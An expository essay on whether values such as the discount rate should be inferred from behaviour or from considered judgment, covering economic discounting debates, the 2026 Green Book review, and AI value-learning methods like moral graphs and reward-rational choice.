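Ana won't save alone, because −40 is worse than nothing, but she would vote for a rule that made all ten save. She would be happiest if the other nine saved and she didn't, so a voluntary scheme would collapse if her neighbours thought as she does. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

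An observer with access to Ana's bank account could correctly infer that she values a future person's dollar at less than a third of her own. But her vote depends mainly on how she weighs future people against her neighbours, who pay nine tenths of the cost, and her account contains no evidence about that. If she gave her neighbours a weight above about 0.56, she would vote against the rule, but her private saving would be the same.

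Economists disagree about what the isolation paradox implies for the discount rate. In *The Isolation Paradox and the Discount Rate for Benefit-Cost Analysis*, Warr and Wright (1981) built a three-period model in which people care about later generations in the way earlier writers had assumed. The market rate was still the right one for public projects in their model, whether or not the paradox held. Caplin and Leahy also conclude that altruism does not by itself justify a lower rate. So the paradox is a good reason not to predict votes from savings, but it doesn't determine what the discount rate should be.

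In the paradox, Ana applies one set of weights to two situations. The philosopher Mark Sagoff argued in the 1980s that people use different standards as consumers and as citizens. He had asked his students about Disney's plan for a ski resort at Mineral King, a wild valley in California. Few wanted to visit the valley as it was, and many more would have gone there to ski, yet nearly all of them thought the government was wrong to allow the resort. A planner that learned from their holiday bookings would have built it. However, the students were only giving an opinion in class, and they didn't have to give up any skiing to protect the valley.

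Sen argued in his 1977 essay "Rational Fools" that moral standards can also affect private choices. In his example, two boys find a large apple and a small one. The first boy lets the second choose, and is indignant when he takes the large one. The first says he would have taken the small one himself, and the second can't see why he is complaining, since that is the apple he got. The first boy would have taken it out of politeness, but anyone watching would have concluded that he likes small apples. Sen used the word "commitment" for acting on a principle even when it leaves one worse off. Behaviour therefore contains evidence of people's principles, but an observer who sees only the choice can't tell them apart from tastes.

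### From what people say to what they would say

People asked for their judgments may have the facts wrong or may never have thought about the question. Philosophers and economists have often responded by idealising, which means appealing to what people would want under better conditions. The economist John Harsanyi defined a person's true preferences as the ones they would have if they knew the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a suitable state of mind.

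The philosopher Peter Railton used the example of Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. If he understood his condition, he would want his actual self to drink clear fluids. On Railton's account, what is good for Lonnie depends on what this better-informed Lonnie would want for him.

In a 2004 paper, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky extended the idea to humanity as a whole. He proposed that a powerful AI should aim at our coherent extrapolated volition, roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. The AI would act where these extrapolated wishes agree. In one of his simple examples, a man asks for box A because he believes it contains a diamond. If the diamond is in box B and he knew that, he would want box B.

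Lonnie and the man with the boxes are each missing one fact, but people can also disagree about values, and the standard objection is that reflection may not then lead to a single answer. Discounting is a real case. Arrow saw that treating generations equally seemed to require enormous saving, and gave up equal treatment. Dasgupta faced the same problem, kept δ at zero and concluded that η must be higher. Neither had overlooked a fact. An AI that tried to work out what a fully informed economist would think about δ could reach either answer, depending on which economist it started from or which argument it imagined the economist hearing first.

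Yudkowsky anticipated some of this. He called it "spread" when the extrapolation becomes unpredictable, and wanted the AI to be cautious about acting in such cases. This caution makes the proposal safer, but it would probably leave the AI without guidance on the questions that divide thoughtful people.

Idealisation also introduces its own values. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that anyone who corrects preferences has to decide what counts as full information and which circumstances distort a choice, and that the preferences themselves can't determine the answer. Harsanyi, for example, excluded malice and envy from the preferences that society should count. Most people would agree with him, but he made that ethical judgment before counting anyone's preferences.

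A more modest idealisation is easier to defend. A developer can tell people how rich their descendants are likely to be, give them time to think and ask them again, without claiming to know what they would conclude after unlimited reflection.

### Moral graphs and thick models of value

In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on value alignment and found that most rely heavily on preferences as a stand-in for values, which they never define.

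Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman of the Meaning Alignment Institute tried something different in 2024. They developed a way to collect considered values and combine them into what they call a moral graph. It works like this:

1. A participant considers a hard case, such as how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion.
2. A language model interviews the participant about what they would pay attention to when choosing a good response. Some people began by saying that the Bible forbids abortion. On reflection, they talked about whether the girl could consult trusted mentors, and how her choice related to her own faith and conscience.
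3. The system records these points of attention as a value. It leaves out slogans, along with anything that matters only as a means to something else.
4. Participants look at pairs of values and judge whether someone would become wiser, in that situation, by following one rather than the other.
5. Each judgment becomes a link pointing to the wiser value, and an algorithm uses the whole network of links to find the values that come out on top.

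Developers could then use the winning values to write or select the chatbot's responses, although the method itself stops before that step.

The three researchers tried this with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive questions, and 89% thought the result was fair, even if their own value had not won. That is a high level of agreement on a subject like abortion, where a vote between "pro-life" and "pro-choice" would leave a large group on the losing side.

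But participants can find a process fair even if it missed their real values. The interviewer was a language model, and people may go along with whatever it suggests. Edelman and colleagues raise this worry about long conversations with AI systems in general, where it becomes hard to distinguish what users would have said on their own from what they merely accepted. The filter in step 3 is also less neutral than it looks. Someone who believes that scripture settles the question might say his first answer was his value and the interview replaced it with something more agreeable to other people.

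Edelman and colleagues, who include all three inventors of the moral graph, treat it as an early example of what they call thick models of value. A thin model records only that a person prefers A to B, while a thick one also records what the preference is about and why she holds it. If someone puts her career ahead of her friends, preference data look the same whether she is ambitious or under pressure from her family. Written principles contain more information, but their meaning can be just as unclear. If a developer tells a chatbot to be helpful and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam, the principle doesn't settle what the chatbot should do, because supplying the answers would help the student pass and refusing would help the student learn.

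They describe several ways to add the missing structure. A system could accept only certain kinds of consideration as values, as the moral graph does, or check whether a supposed norm is part of a real community's practice. It could favour considerations that prove useful to many different people. It could also require a reason for thinking that a new value improves on an old one, for instance because it corrects an error. Such a system could distinguish the rejection of slavery from a change in fashion, whereas preference data shows both only as changes in what people choose.

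Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical, with few implementations. Knowing a person's reasons also doesn't establish how much weight each one should get. A woman might want to protect a forest because her grandchildren will walk in it, but a planner would still need to know how much timber she would give up to protect it.

### How much an impartial society would save

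The best-known difficulty for the impartiality argument concerns weights. Arrow rejected a δ of zero because it would require people to save at least two thirds of their income. Dasgupta calculated that Stern's values for δ and η would require them to save 97.5%.

The calculation uses a simple model in which investments earn a constant return i and all growth comes from saving. On the best possible path, the discount rate equals the return, so i = δ + ηg, and consumption grows at the rate g = (i − δ)/η. If people save a share s of their income, capital grows at the rate s × i. Capital and consumption grow together on this path, which gives

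**s = (i − δ) / (ηi)**

With a return of 4%, Stern's δ of 0.1% and his η of 1, this is 3.9/4, or 97.5%. The table shows the results for other values. The last two columns use the same δ and η in the Ramsey rule, with Stern's growth forecast of 1.3%, and apply the result to the $1 million flood loss.

| δ (% a year) | η | Share of income saved | r (% a year) | $1 million in 100 years, valued today |
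|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 97.5% | 1.4 | $249,000 |
| 1 | 1 | 75% | 2.3 | $103,000 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 50% | 2.95 | $55,000 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 49% | 2.7 | $70,000 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 33% | 4.0 | $20,000 |

Raising δ to 1% reduces the required saving surprisingly little. Even with Arrow's preferred figures, a δ of 1% and an η of 1.5, people would have to save half their income. Raising η reduces saving more, because it makes extra consumption less valuable to later generations who are already rich. With an η of 3, people would save a third of their income, even with δ close to zero.

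This preserves impartiality but weakens the case for Stern's climate policy. The discount rate rises to 4%, and preventing the flood is worth only $20,000 today. The case could weaken less in a more realistic model because, as Greaves explains, a high η also gives extra weight to people who turn out poorer than those paying for the policy, either because they live in poor countries or because the future goes badly. Climate change is likely to hurt many such people.

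The model also leaves out technical progress. If inventions will make later generations richer anyway, people today have less reason to save for them. Some economists have answered Arrow with this argument.

Arrow took another argument from the economist Tjalling Koopmans. If history never ends, δ is zero and nobody gets richer, an investment that costs $100 now and pays one cent a year forever has an unlimited total benefit. Almost any sacrifice by the first generation would then be worthwhile. Dasgupta replied that an arbitrarily small δ is enough to make the total finite. That is mathematically correct, but a finite total can still be enormous, so a minuscule δ would barely reduce the first generation's sacrifice. At Stern's 0.1%, however, a cent a year forever is worth only about $10, so the $100 investment is not worthwhile.

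### Partiality towards the present

Cowen and Parfit could accept all of these savings figures. In their view, the claim that future well-being is as valuable as present well-being is about which outcomes are better, and people may not be obliged to bring about the best outcome if it requires too great a sacrifice. Parents can spend money on their own children without believing that other children matter less.

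Arrow defended something similar, but he built it into the discount rate. He thought people have obligations to themselves as well as to others, so each generation may give itself extra weight while treating all later generations alike. For example, people today might give themselves a weight of 1 and everyone born later a weight of 0.6, whether they live in 2126 or 2226.

No generation controls what the next one does with its inheritance, so each must guess how much its successors will save. Arrow drew on a 1968 analysis of this game by Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak. Society ends up saving roughly as it would with a constant discount rate, even though no generation discounts the future that way. An economist who inferred values from this society's savings would conclude that it cares less about 2226 than about 2126, and would be wrong about every generation in it. Arrow offered the model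 as a basis for a positive δ, but it also supports the impartialists' suspicion of savings data.

In *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, Mogensen suggests that philosophers may have agreed on a zero δ because they neglected reasons of this kind, which depend on who is acting. Parfit had objected to using them, partly because partiality gives no reason to discount grave harms. A father may buy his daughter a bicycle instead of giving the money to a stranger, but he may not poison the stranger's well to save money for the bicycle. If emitting carbon is more like poisoning the well, partiality doesn't justify discounting the damage.

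An AI planner's choices depend on which version of partiality its designers give it. A planner with Arrow's weights in its reward would treat a death in 2126 as a smaller loss than a death today. One with equal weights and a separate limit on how much it may ask of people now would treat the two deaths as equally bad, and would look harder for cheap ways to prevent the later one.

### Who can put a number on it

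Mintz-Woo supports the prescriptive approach but doubts that moral philosophers should choose the numbers. He argues that moral theories give reasons for only a few critical values. Impartiality points to a δ of exactly zero, and caring only about the worst-off corresponds to an η of infinity, but no philosophical argument leads to an η of 2. He worries that philosophers will favour values like zero because those are the ones they know how to argue for.

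Mintz-Woo also builds on Dasgupta's complaint that Stern took δ from philosophy and η from consumer behaviour. The two parameters play the same kind of role, since many different pairs produce the same discount rate. So if philosophers should set δ, they should also set η, which Mintz-Woo finds implausible. He concedes that someone could instead conclude that philosophers should set both. He also does not claim that a δ of zero is wrong. Its defenders can reply that zero is special because it means giving no weight to dates, so anyone who wants another number has to explain where it came from.

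Considered judgment can produce numbers for η, though not from theory alone. Greaves describes a thought experiment by the economist Anthony Atkinson, in which someone takes money from a person with £50,000 and carries it in a leaky bucket to a person with £20,000. The task is to judge how much could leak out before the transfer stopped being worthwhile. Someone who would accept a loss of up to 40% is committed to an η of about 0.55. A limit of 60% gives an η of 1, and 80% gives roughly 1.75.

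These answers can conflict with people's other judgments. With an η of 0.55 and Stern's δ, the savings formula gives a savings rate of 177% of income, which is impossible and means the model has no best plan. A person who gave the 40% answer has to revise it, reject the model or accept a higher δ. Most people have never seen these consequences side by side, so a survey that asked only about the bucket would record an opinion they might soon abandon.

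Mintz-Woo would therefore give extra weight to the intuitions of people who have worked with the parameters and know what happens when they change. Many of those people are economists, whom critics already accuse of imposing their own ethics. The moral graph is another way to find expertise. In the 2024 trial, values from women who had sought advice about abortion often ranked at the top, although nobody had named them as experts beforehand. But that trial produced descriptions of what to pay attention to, and someone would still have to turn such descriptions into numbers for δ and η to get a discount rate.

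## The case for using both, or for dropping the choice

Dasgupta objected when Stern took δ from philosophy and η from studies of consumers. Defending such a mixture requires a rule for combining the two kinds of evidence, and economists and AI researchers have proposed some. One group treats acts and statements as clues to the same hidden preference and combines them statistically. Another starts from behaviour and discards choices that fail a test of soundness. Other researchers think AI systems should not aim at preferences at all.

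### One preference, several clues

Hong Jun Jeon, Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan set out the statistical version in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020). They noticed that almost anything a person does around a robot is a choice from some set of options. Someone who pushes a robot's arm away from a vase could have left it alone. Someone who says "keep clear of the vase" could have said something else or kept quiet. For each kind of signal, the designer specifies what else the person could have done, and what robot behaviour each option stands for. The noisy-rational formula then covers all of them:

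P(c | R) = e^(βR(c)) / Σ e^(βR(c′))

Here c is what the person did or said, and the sum runs over everything they could have done or said. R is a hypothesis about the person's values, and R(c) is the expected reward, under that hypothesis, of the behaviour c stands for. The reliability parameter β can differ between kinds of signal.

Suppose a financial assistant is trying to work out how its user Maya feels about the $100 she has left over each month. Putting it in her pension is worth one point more to her than spending it if she is patient, and one point less if she is impatient. This month she spends the money. Later, after reading about pensions, she says she would rather save it. The designer trusts this considered statement more, and gives it a β of 2 and the spending a β of 1.

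| Evidence | β | Probability if Maya is patient | Probability if Maya is impatient | Chance that she is patient, given the evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | – | 50% |
| She spends the $100 | 1 | 27% | 73% | 27% |
| She says she would rather save | 2 | 88% | 12% | 73% |

The assistant concludes that Maya is probably patient. If the designer had trusted the spending more and swapped the two values of β, the final figure would have been 27%. The formula combines the two sources consistently, but somebody must first decide how far to trust each one, and much of the economists' argument was about that decision.

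The method also assumes there is one preference to find. Suppose Maya enjoys spending but sincerely believes she ought to save, and no amount of reflection would change either. If the assistant has watched her spend for 100 months, its conclusion depends on how often it has also asked her opinion. If it has asked 60 times, it puts the odds at hundreds of millions to one in favour of her being patient, but if it has asked 40 times, it is equally sure that she is impatient. This is a serious problem for AI developers, who can log thousands of clicks for every considered answer they collect.

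A more flexible assistant could consider any strength of preference. Given equal numbers of acts and statements, it would estimate that saving is worth about 0.4 points more to Maya than spending. It would then predict that she spends the money in 40% of months and favours saving in 70% of her answers, but she spends it every month and favours saving in every answer. A designer who compared the predictions with the data would at least see that the model was wrong.

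Sometimes a conflict between what people do and what they say is easy to resolve. If Maya spends her own money but tells the assistant that the government should raise pensions, she is answering two different questions, and the designer can model the answers separately. Combining signals works best when they are clearly about the same thing, the way a push on the robot's arm and a shouted warning are both about the vase.

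### Throwing out suspect choices

The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel took a different route in *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009). They wanted to judge people's welfare from their choices even when those choices conflict, and without assuming a hidden preference behind them. Along with each choice, they record the conditions in which the person made it, such as which option was the default or how far ahead the person was deciding. The analyst then proceeds roughly as follows:

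1. Throw out choices when there is evidence that the person misunderstood the options or that the decision process went wrong.
2. Rank x above y if, in the choices that remain, the person never picks y when x is available.
3. Where the remaining choices conflict, leave x and y unranked.

One of their examples is an American visitor to London who looks left and steps in front of a car coming from the right. Nobody would infer that the visitor wanted to be hit. The visitor was mistaken about the options, so the analyst can disregard the choice.

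Discounting is harder because of present bias, the extra weight people give to rewards they can have now. Suppose Tom can give up $100 for a larger sum a year later. If the $100 is not due until next year, he accepts anything over $103. If he has the cash in his hand, he wants at least $120. Under Bernheim and Rangel's rule, a return of $125 is better for Tom than keeping the money, and a return of $102 is worse. His choices conflict at $110, so the rule doesn't rank the two options.

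To get one, the analyst would have to throw out either Tom's plans or his decisions on the spot, and many people would throw out the decisions. But Tom knows what $110 next year means, so his mistake, if it is one, differs from the pedestrian's. To call his impatience a malfunction, the analyst must first make the same judgment that Pigou made about the "telescopic faculty".

Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden made a broader version of this objection in *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016). They argued that much of behavioural economics treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. The economist's job is then to remove the faults and find out what the inner agent wants. They considered a man in a cafeteria who takes whichever of cake or fruit is at the front of the display. Even with complete information,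 unlimited attention and perfect self-control, he may still want whichever he sees first. He has made no error of reasoning that the economist could correct, so there may be no purified preference to find.

Bernheim and Rangel can partly answer this objection, because their ranking rule doesn't refer to an inner agent and they are willing to leave cake and fruit unranked. But the objection still applies to step 1, where an analyst who discards the choice of cake has to explain what went wrong with it. The explanation "he would have chosen fruit if he had been thinking properly" assumes what Infante and his co-authors deny.

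The filter therefore works best on mistakes of fact. A video platform that learns from clicks can safely ignore a tap that the user reversed within a second, because that user resembles the pedestrian. A user who watches videos until three in the morning looks more like the man in the cafeteria. The platform's engineers may have good reasons for ignoring the late-night viewing, but they would be relying on a view about how people should spend their nights.

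### Standards for a role

If Maya has no single preference about saving, an assistant could stop looking for one. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that AI researchers have treated preferences as more basic than they are. People construct their preferences from reasons and values, and may be unable or unwilling to put all those values on one scale. These preferences change over time and between contexts. A learned reward can still work for narrow tasks where people are willing to trade one consideration off against another. But they think it is unclear what it would mean for a general assistant to match a person's preferences once those preferences change or conflict.

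They propose that an AI system should instead follow standards suited to its social role, negotiated by everyone with a stake in the system. A system with a narrow job would follow criteria specific to that job, while a general-purpose assistant would aim at the ideal of a good assistant. There would be many systems with different standards, rather than one system serving the combined preferences of humanity.

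A good human pension adviser already works somewhat like this. She can show Maya what $100 a month would grow into, check that Maya can afford it, remind her that she said she wanted to save, offer to set up an automatic transfer, and then let her choose. The adviser can do all this without deciding whether Maya is really a patient person. Maya's spending and her stated wishes are both useful to the adviser, but neither defines good advice.

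The proposal also changes how developers should read ratings. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that current methods confuse a judgment under a particular norm with an overall preference. A rater who marks one chatbot answer as more harmful than another has applied a standard, and might still have enjoyed the more harmful answer more. Developers who pool that rating with general likes and dislikes lose track of the standard the rater applied.

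Thick models of value, such as the moral graph, are also meant to record people's reasons. Role standards would add a limit on which reasons count in a given job. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe their paper as a broad research agenda and say they don't aim to prove any one claim decisively.

The choice between behaviour and judgment doesn't quite go away, though. Somebody still has to find out the standards for a pension adviser, either by watching what respected advisers do or by asking people what advisers should do. But that question may be easier, because a philosopher who holds that δ is zero and an economist who infers 2% from markets could agree that an adviser must state which rate she used.

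Some roles also require an AI to use a specific number. An AI system that appraises flood barriers for a government has to discount future costs and benefits, and requiring it to disclose its discount rate doesn't settle which rate it should use. A civil servant in the same job would look the rate up.

### How Britain set its rate in 2026

In Britain, the civil servant would find the discount rate in HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2013), which government departments must follow when they propose significant public spending. The Treasury last updated the book on 28 October 2026. The rate is a role standard because it applies whatever the civil servant thinks about future generations. HM Treasury says that before 2003 the rate reflected the return the money would have earned in the private sector. Since then, the Treasury has used the Ramsey rule, plus an allowance for risk.

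The Treasury appointed two economists to review the discount rate in December 2025, including whether the government should go back to using market returns. In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, Freeman and Groom (2026) recommended staying with the Ramsey rule, arguing that the Green Book defines social value through welfare economics and the rate should follow the same principle. This puts them closer to the prescriptive camp, although they chose the rule's inputs using statistics and expert opinion as well as ethics.

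| | Before the review | Range they found plausible | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference (δ) | 0.5% | 0 or 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Elasticity of marginal utility (η) | 1 | 1 to 1.5 | 1.25 |
| Growth in consumption per person (g) | 2% | 1% to 1.75% | 1.5% |
| Allowance for rare disasters | none | −1% to 0 | −0.5% |
| **Result of the rule** | **2.5%** | | **1.875%** |
| Risk-free rate adopted | 2.5% | | 2% |
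| Addition for risk | 1% | | 1% |
| **Discount rate, first 30 years** | **3.5%** | | **3%** |

The third line changed because the old growth figure came from the second half of the twentieth century, and consumption has grown more slowly since. For η, they took the middle of the range that recent evidence supports. They also recommended using the same 1.25 to weigh rich against poor people alive today, so that an extra pound counts about 2.4 times as much for someone with half the income. The disaster term is new. A small chance of a severe slump makes it more worthwhile to set something aside, which lowers the rate. Putting the pieces together gives

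r = 0.5% + 1.25 × 1.5% − 0.5% = 1.875%

Freeman and Groom warned against taking the Ramsey rule too literally, since it simplifies what governments care about and its inputs are hard to measure. So instead of recommending this figure, they compared it with other sources. Inflation-protected British government bonds were paying between 1.7% and 2.2% a year in June 2026, depending on the length of the loan. Their survey of experts and other stakeholders, and much of the guidance that other governments use, also pointed to about 2%, so they rounded up to 2%.

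Bond yields served in this process as a check on an estimate that began from a theory of welfare. Freeman and Groom value the comparison because a large gap between the two rates may mean that the growth forecast is wrong, and they recommend an early review of the rate if bond yields stay negative for long. They never argue that the government should care about the future exactly as much as bondholders do. Barrage and Nordhaus responded to falling interest rates by lowering δ, whereas Freeman and Groom would first re-examine g.

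An AI developer could copy this division of labour, though the review doesn't cover AI. Suppose a developer trains a chatbot on the considered principle that it should help students learn, and assumes that hints teach more than full solutions. If most students abandon their exercises after the second hint, the developer should question the assumption about hints. Their behaviour is good evidence about what works, but much weaker evidence about whether learning matters.

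### What changed, and what the Treasury accepted

The half-point cut from 3.5% to 3% has little to do with ethics. The new values of η and g lower the rule's result by 0.125 points, but rounding up to 2% cancels this. δ did not change, so the whole cut comes from the change in the allowance for disasters.

According to the University of York (2026), where Freeman works, ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and another five in part. They adopted the 3% rate and agreed to review it every five years. The university describes the change as giving greater weight to the long term. This is true of the calculation, but the government's view of how much future people matter has not changed.

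Freeman and Groom wanted to take some ethical questions out of the discount rate. Until 2026, analysts of very long projects also had to show results with a δ of zero. The review recommended dropping this test so that every project has one official present value. It also recommended publishing undiscounted costs and benefits for each year, so that people can discuss fairness between generations separately. For effects more than 125 years away, it recommended replacing the standard rates with a full welfare analysis. Prices would reflect environmental scarcity. If a valley's value rises with incomes at 1.5% a year, its discounted value falls by only about 1.5% a year at a 3% discount rate. This partly answers Broome's complaint about treating valleys like timber.

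The recommended rate also falls over time, to 2.5% after 30 years and 2.25% after 75, mainly because growth might slow permanently. For projects that pay off most when society is in serious trouble, such as pandemic preparations, Freeman and Groom recommended a rate 1.5 percentage points lower throughout. The table applies these schedules to the $1 million flood loss a century away.

| Schedule | Value today |
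|---|---|
| Green Book before the review | $51,000 |
| Review's standard schedule | $78,000 |
| Review's schedule for protection against social disasters | $339,000 |

A $100,000 barrier fails under both the old schedule and the new standard one, but it passes easily if the Treasury treats it as disaster protection. An ordinary local flood probably wouldn't qualify as a disaster, though one that was part of a wider climate collapse might. Freeman and Groom note that climate economists have long used this reasoning to justify cutting emissions. For this project, how the Treasury classifies the barrier matters far more than the half-point cut.

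### When the sources disagree

The rule alone gives a rate of 0% with the lowest plausible value of every input and about 3.1% with the highest. Preventing the flood is worth $1 million at the lower rate and $46,000 at the higher one. The 2% figure therefore looks solid in large part because the bond yields, the survey and the foreign guidance also support it.

Those sources may also be less independent than they look. People who answer a survey about discount rates often know what bonds are paying and what other governments do. Many governments followed Britain after its Green Book introduced declining rates in 2003. Agreement among four estimates is weaker evidence if the people who made them drew on one another's work.

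A check against market rates also depends on which rate the analyst picks. In *The Social Discount Rate Shift*, a November 2026 discussion from the York Health Economics Consortium, one consultant compares the new Green Book rate of 3% with five-year government bonds paying around 5%. That 5% is not adjusted for inflation, whereas the Green Book rate and the yields Freeman and Groom used are.

The addition for risk is a better test of the method, because the sources disagreed about it. Public projects tend to pay off more when the economy is doing well and people need the money less, so Freeman and Groom raise the discount rate. The table shows the addition each source suggested and what the flood would be worth if the analyst added it to 2% and kept the rate constant for a century.

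| Source | Addition for risk | $1 million in 100 years, valued today |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare model | 0.5% | $85,000 |
| Survey | about 1% | $52,000 |
| Financial markets | 1.9% | $22,000 |
| Foreign guidance | 0% to 2% | $138,000 to $20,000 |

The market figure starts from the roughly 5% that British shares return above safe assets. It falls to 1.9% because the average public project carries less than half the risk of the stock market and the government bears risk more cheaply than private investors do.

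Freeman and Groom chose 1% "after balancing all this evidence." They give reasons for distrusting the extremes, but no formula that would lead another economist to the same number. Their choice is also hard to reconcile with using markets purely as a check, since it is twice the rate their welfare model supports. They argue that a good theory of welfare ought to help explain how financial markets behave, so a large gap between the two counts against the theory. A strict prescriptivist could reply that the gap might equally count against the markets.

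Bond yields have also differed from the Green Book's risk-free rate. For much of the decade before 2022, inflation-linked British bonds had negative yields, so investors were paying to lend to the government, while the Green Book's rate was 2.5%. Freeman and Groom attribute the gap to special factors such as quantitative easing, the central bank's programme of buying bonds. That explanation is reasonable, but they accepted the market's figure when it was close to their own and explained it away when it was not. An analyst who does this can always report agreement. The check would be harder to pass if they stated in advance which conditions would make the market evidence unreliable. Their proposed trigger for an early review is a step in this direction, because it commits the Treasury to investigate before anyone knows what the investigation will find.

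Millner and Heal handle disagreement more explicitly. They think some of the ethical disputes about discounting will never end, so they look for ways to combine rival theories of social welfare without choosing one. They find that several methods in the literature recommend very low risk-free rates for the distant future.

A simple average shows why. If Stern's 1.4% and Nordhaus's 5% get equal weight, the two present values of the flood, $249,000 and $7,600, average about $128,000, which corresponds to a constant rate of 2.1%. Averaging the rates themselves would give 3.2% and a value of only $43,000. Averaging present values gives a rate of 3% over ten years and 1.6% over three hundred. The rate falls towards the lower of the two because, as the horizon lengthens, the theory with the higher rate contributes almost nothing to the total.

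People can write this rule down and check it before they know the answer. It is less of a compromise than it sounds, since Stern's theory supplies 97% of the averaged value at a hundred years. Adding a theory with little weight can also change the result substantially. Suppose someone includes a third theory, with a discount rate of zero and a weight of only 10%, and splits the rest equally between Stern and Nordhaus. The value of preventing the flood rises from $128,000 to about $215,000, and nearly half of the new value comes from the third theory.

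## Whether values can be recovered from behaviour

Freeman and Groom used bond yields to check a discount rate they had worked out on other grounds. Nordhaus relies on the market much more heavily, because he works backwards from an observed return to the values that could have produced it. He can succeed only if an unlimited supply of the available kind of data would single out one set of values. Econometricians have studied this problem, called identification, for decades, and AI researchers have reached closely matching results for machines that learn goals from behaviour.

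### One interest rate, many values

An analyst who knows the interest rate, r, and the growth rate, g, still can't work out both δ and η from the Ramsey rule, r = δ + ηg, because it is one equation with two unknowns. The table shows three pairs of δ and η that fit equally well when r is 5% and g is 2%, and what each implies for the $1 million flood loss a century away if growth later slows.

| δ (% a year) | η | Value today if growth stays at 2% | If growth falls to 1% | If growth stops |
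|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | $7,600 | $85,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 1 | 2 | $7,600 | $52,000 | $370,000 |
| 3 | 1 | $7,600 | $20,000 | $52,000 |

The first pair gives a person in 2126 the same weight as a person today, while the third gives her about a twentieth of that weight. Nobody could detect this difference from the interest rate, and it doesn't affect the flood calculation as long as growth stays at 2%. But if growth stops, the first pair justifies spending nearly twenty times as much as the third.

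A second observation could in principle determine both η and δ. If the interest rate was 3% in another period, when people expected 1% growth, subtracting one equation from the other gives an η of 2 and a δ of 1%. But the analyst has to assume that people's values were the same in both periods, and has to know what growth they expected. If they actually expected 0.8% in the second period, the same calculation gives a δ of about 1.7%.

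She also has to decide which return to use. If η = 1.5 and g = 1.5%, a return of 4.5% implies a δ of 2.25%, while a return of 1% implies a δ of −1.25%, as if people cared more about later generations than about themselves. Economists usually avoid negative values by adding terms for risk, but then δ depends on those terms too.

The technical annexes to Freeman and Groom's review describe two recent calibrations, both with η set at 1.5. The 2023 version of Nordhaus's DICE model treats climate investments as about half as risky as the market, so it adds half of a 5% market risk premium to a safe rate of 2%. With a δ of 1%, the model's required return is consistent with these figures. Johannes Emmerling and colleagues (2025) matched a safe rate of 1% and obtained a δ of 1.546%.

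The lower return led to the higher δ because of how Emmerling's model treats risk. The Ramsey rule alone would give a safe rate above 1.546% whenever growth is positive. Risk brings the rate down to 1% because the people in the model are very averse to it and worry about rare economic disasters, so they accept low returns on safe assets. Well-being a century away counts for 37% of well-being today under DICE's δ, and just over a fifth under Emmerling's. This gap comes from the choice of return and the model of risk, and neither team had to learn anything new about how much people care about the future.

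Freeman and Groom point out that this method treats δ as a residual, meaning whatever the rest of the model leaves unexplained. A high δ could therefore reflect impatience or a mistake about growth, risk, taxes or how markets work. They recommend using market evidence for "triangulation rather than identification."

Mistaken beliefs can also look like impatience. Rawley Heimer and colleagues (2019), cited in the annexes, found that younger people tend to underestimate their chances of survival and older people to overestimate them. In a simple model, a worker who expects a 2% chance of dying each year, but has no pure time preference, saves exactly like one who feels sure of surviving and discounts at 2%. Better information about life expectancy would change only the first worker's saving.

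### Discount factors in choices over time

Market returns combine millions of decisions, so records of individual choices might seem more promising. Econometricians analyse such records with dynamic discrete choice models, in which a person repeatedly picks from a few options and each pick affects what she faces next. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare these models with the ones AI researchers use to infer goals, and find that the two fields arrived independently at nearly the same mathematics. In both, the value of taking action a in situation s is

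Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × E[V(s′)]

Here R is the immediate reward, V(s′) is the value of the situation that follows, and E is the average over what might happen. The discount factor γ is the weight on value that arrives one period later. Under noisy-rational choice, the chance of picking an action is proportional to e^(βQ(s, a)). An observer can work out the differences between the actions' Q values by counting how often the person picks each action, but she cannot tell how much of each Q value comes from the immediate reward and how much from the future.

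Suppose Maya puts $100 into her pension in half the months and spends it in the other half. Saving and spending must have the same Q value for her. If saving gives her one point less enjoyment now than spending, its later benefit must be worth one point today. She might expect 2 points of benefit and give them a weight of 0.5, or expect 1.25 points and give them a weight of 0.8. Or she might give the future no weight and enjoy saving as much as spending.

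John Rust proved in 1994 that, for any discount factor from zero up to just below one, some set of rewards reproduces a person's observed choices exactly. Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar extended the result in 2002. *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2018) notes that researchers often respond by fixing the discount factor at a plausible value such as 0.95. This makes the rest of the model usable, but the researcher has then assumed the person's patience instead of measuring it.

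Some researchers instead look for something that changes the future payoff of a choice without changing its present payoff, which economists call an exclusion restriction. For example, students who buy textbooks can sell them later. If the expected resale price rises by $20 and students will pay $16 more for the book today, their discount factor over that period is 0.8. The researcher has to assume that the resale price is unrelated to how useful the book is now. If resale prices are high because the book is unusually good, students may be paying the extra $16 for its quality rather than its resale value.

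Abbring and Daljord show that even a valid exclusion restriction generally narrows the discount factor to a finite set of values, and not always to one. A simplified example shows why. Suppose news arrives that a games console will bring its owner an extra $100 of enjoyment next year but $100 of extra costs the year after. The news raises what she will pay today by $24, so

100γ − 100γ² = 24

Both γ = 0.4 and γ = 0.6 solve this equation. A patient owner cares more about next year's enjoyment, but she also cares more about the costs that follow, so the two effects can balance at more than one level of patience.

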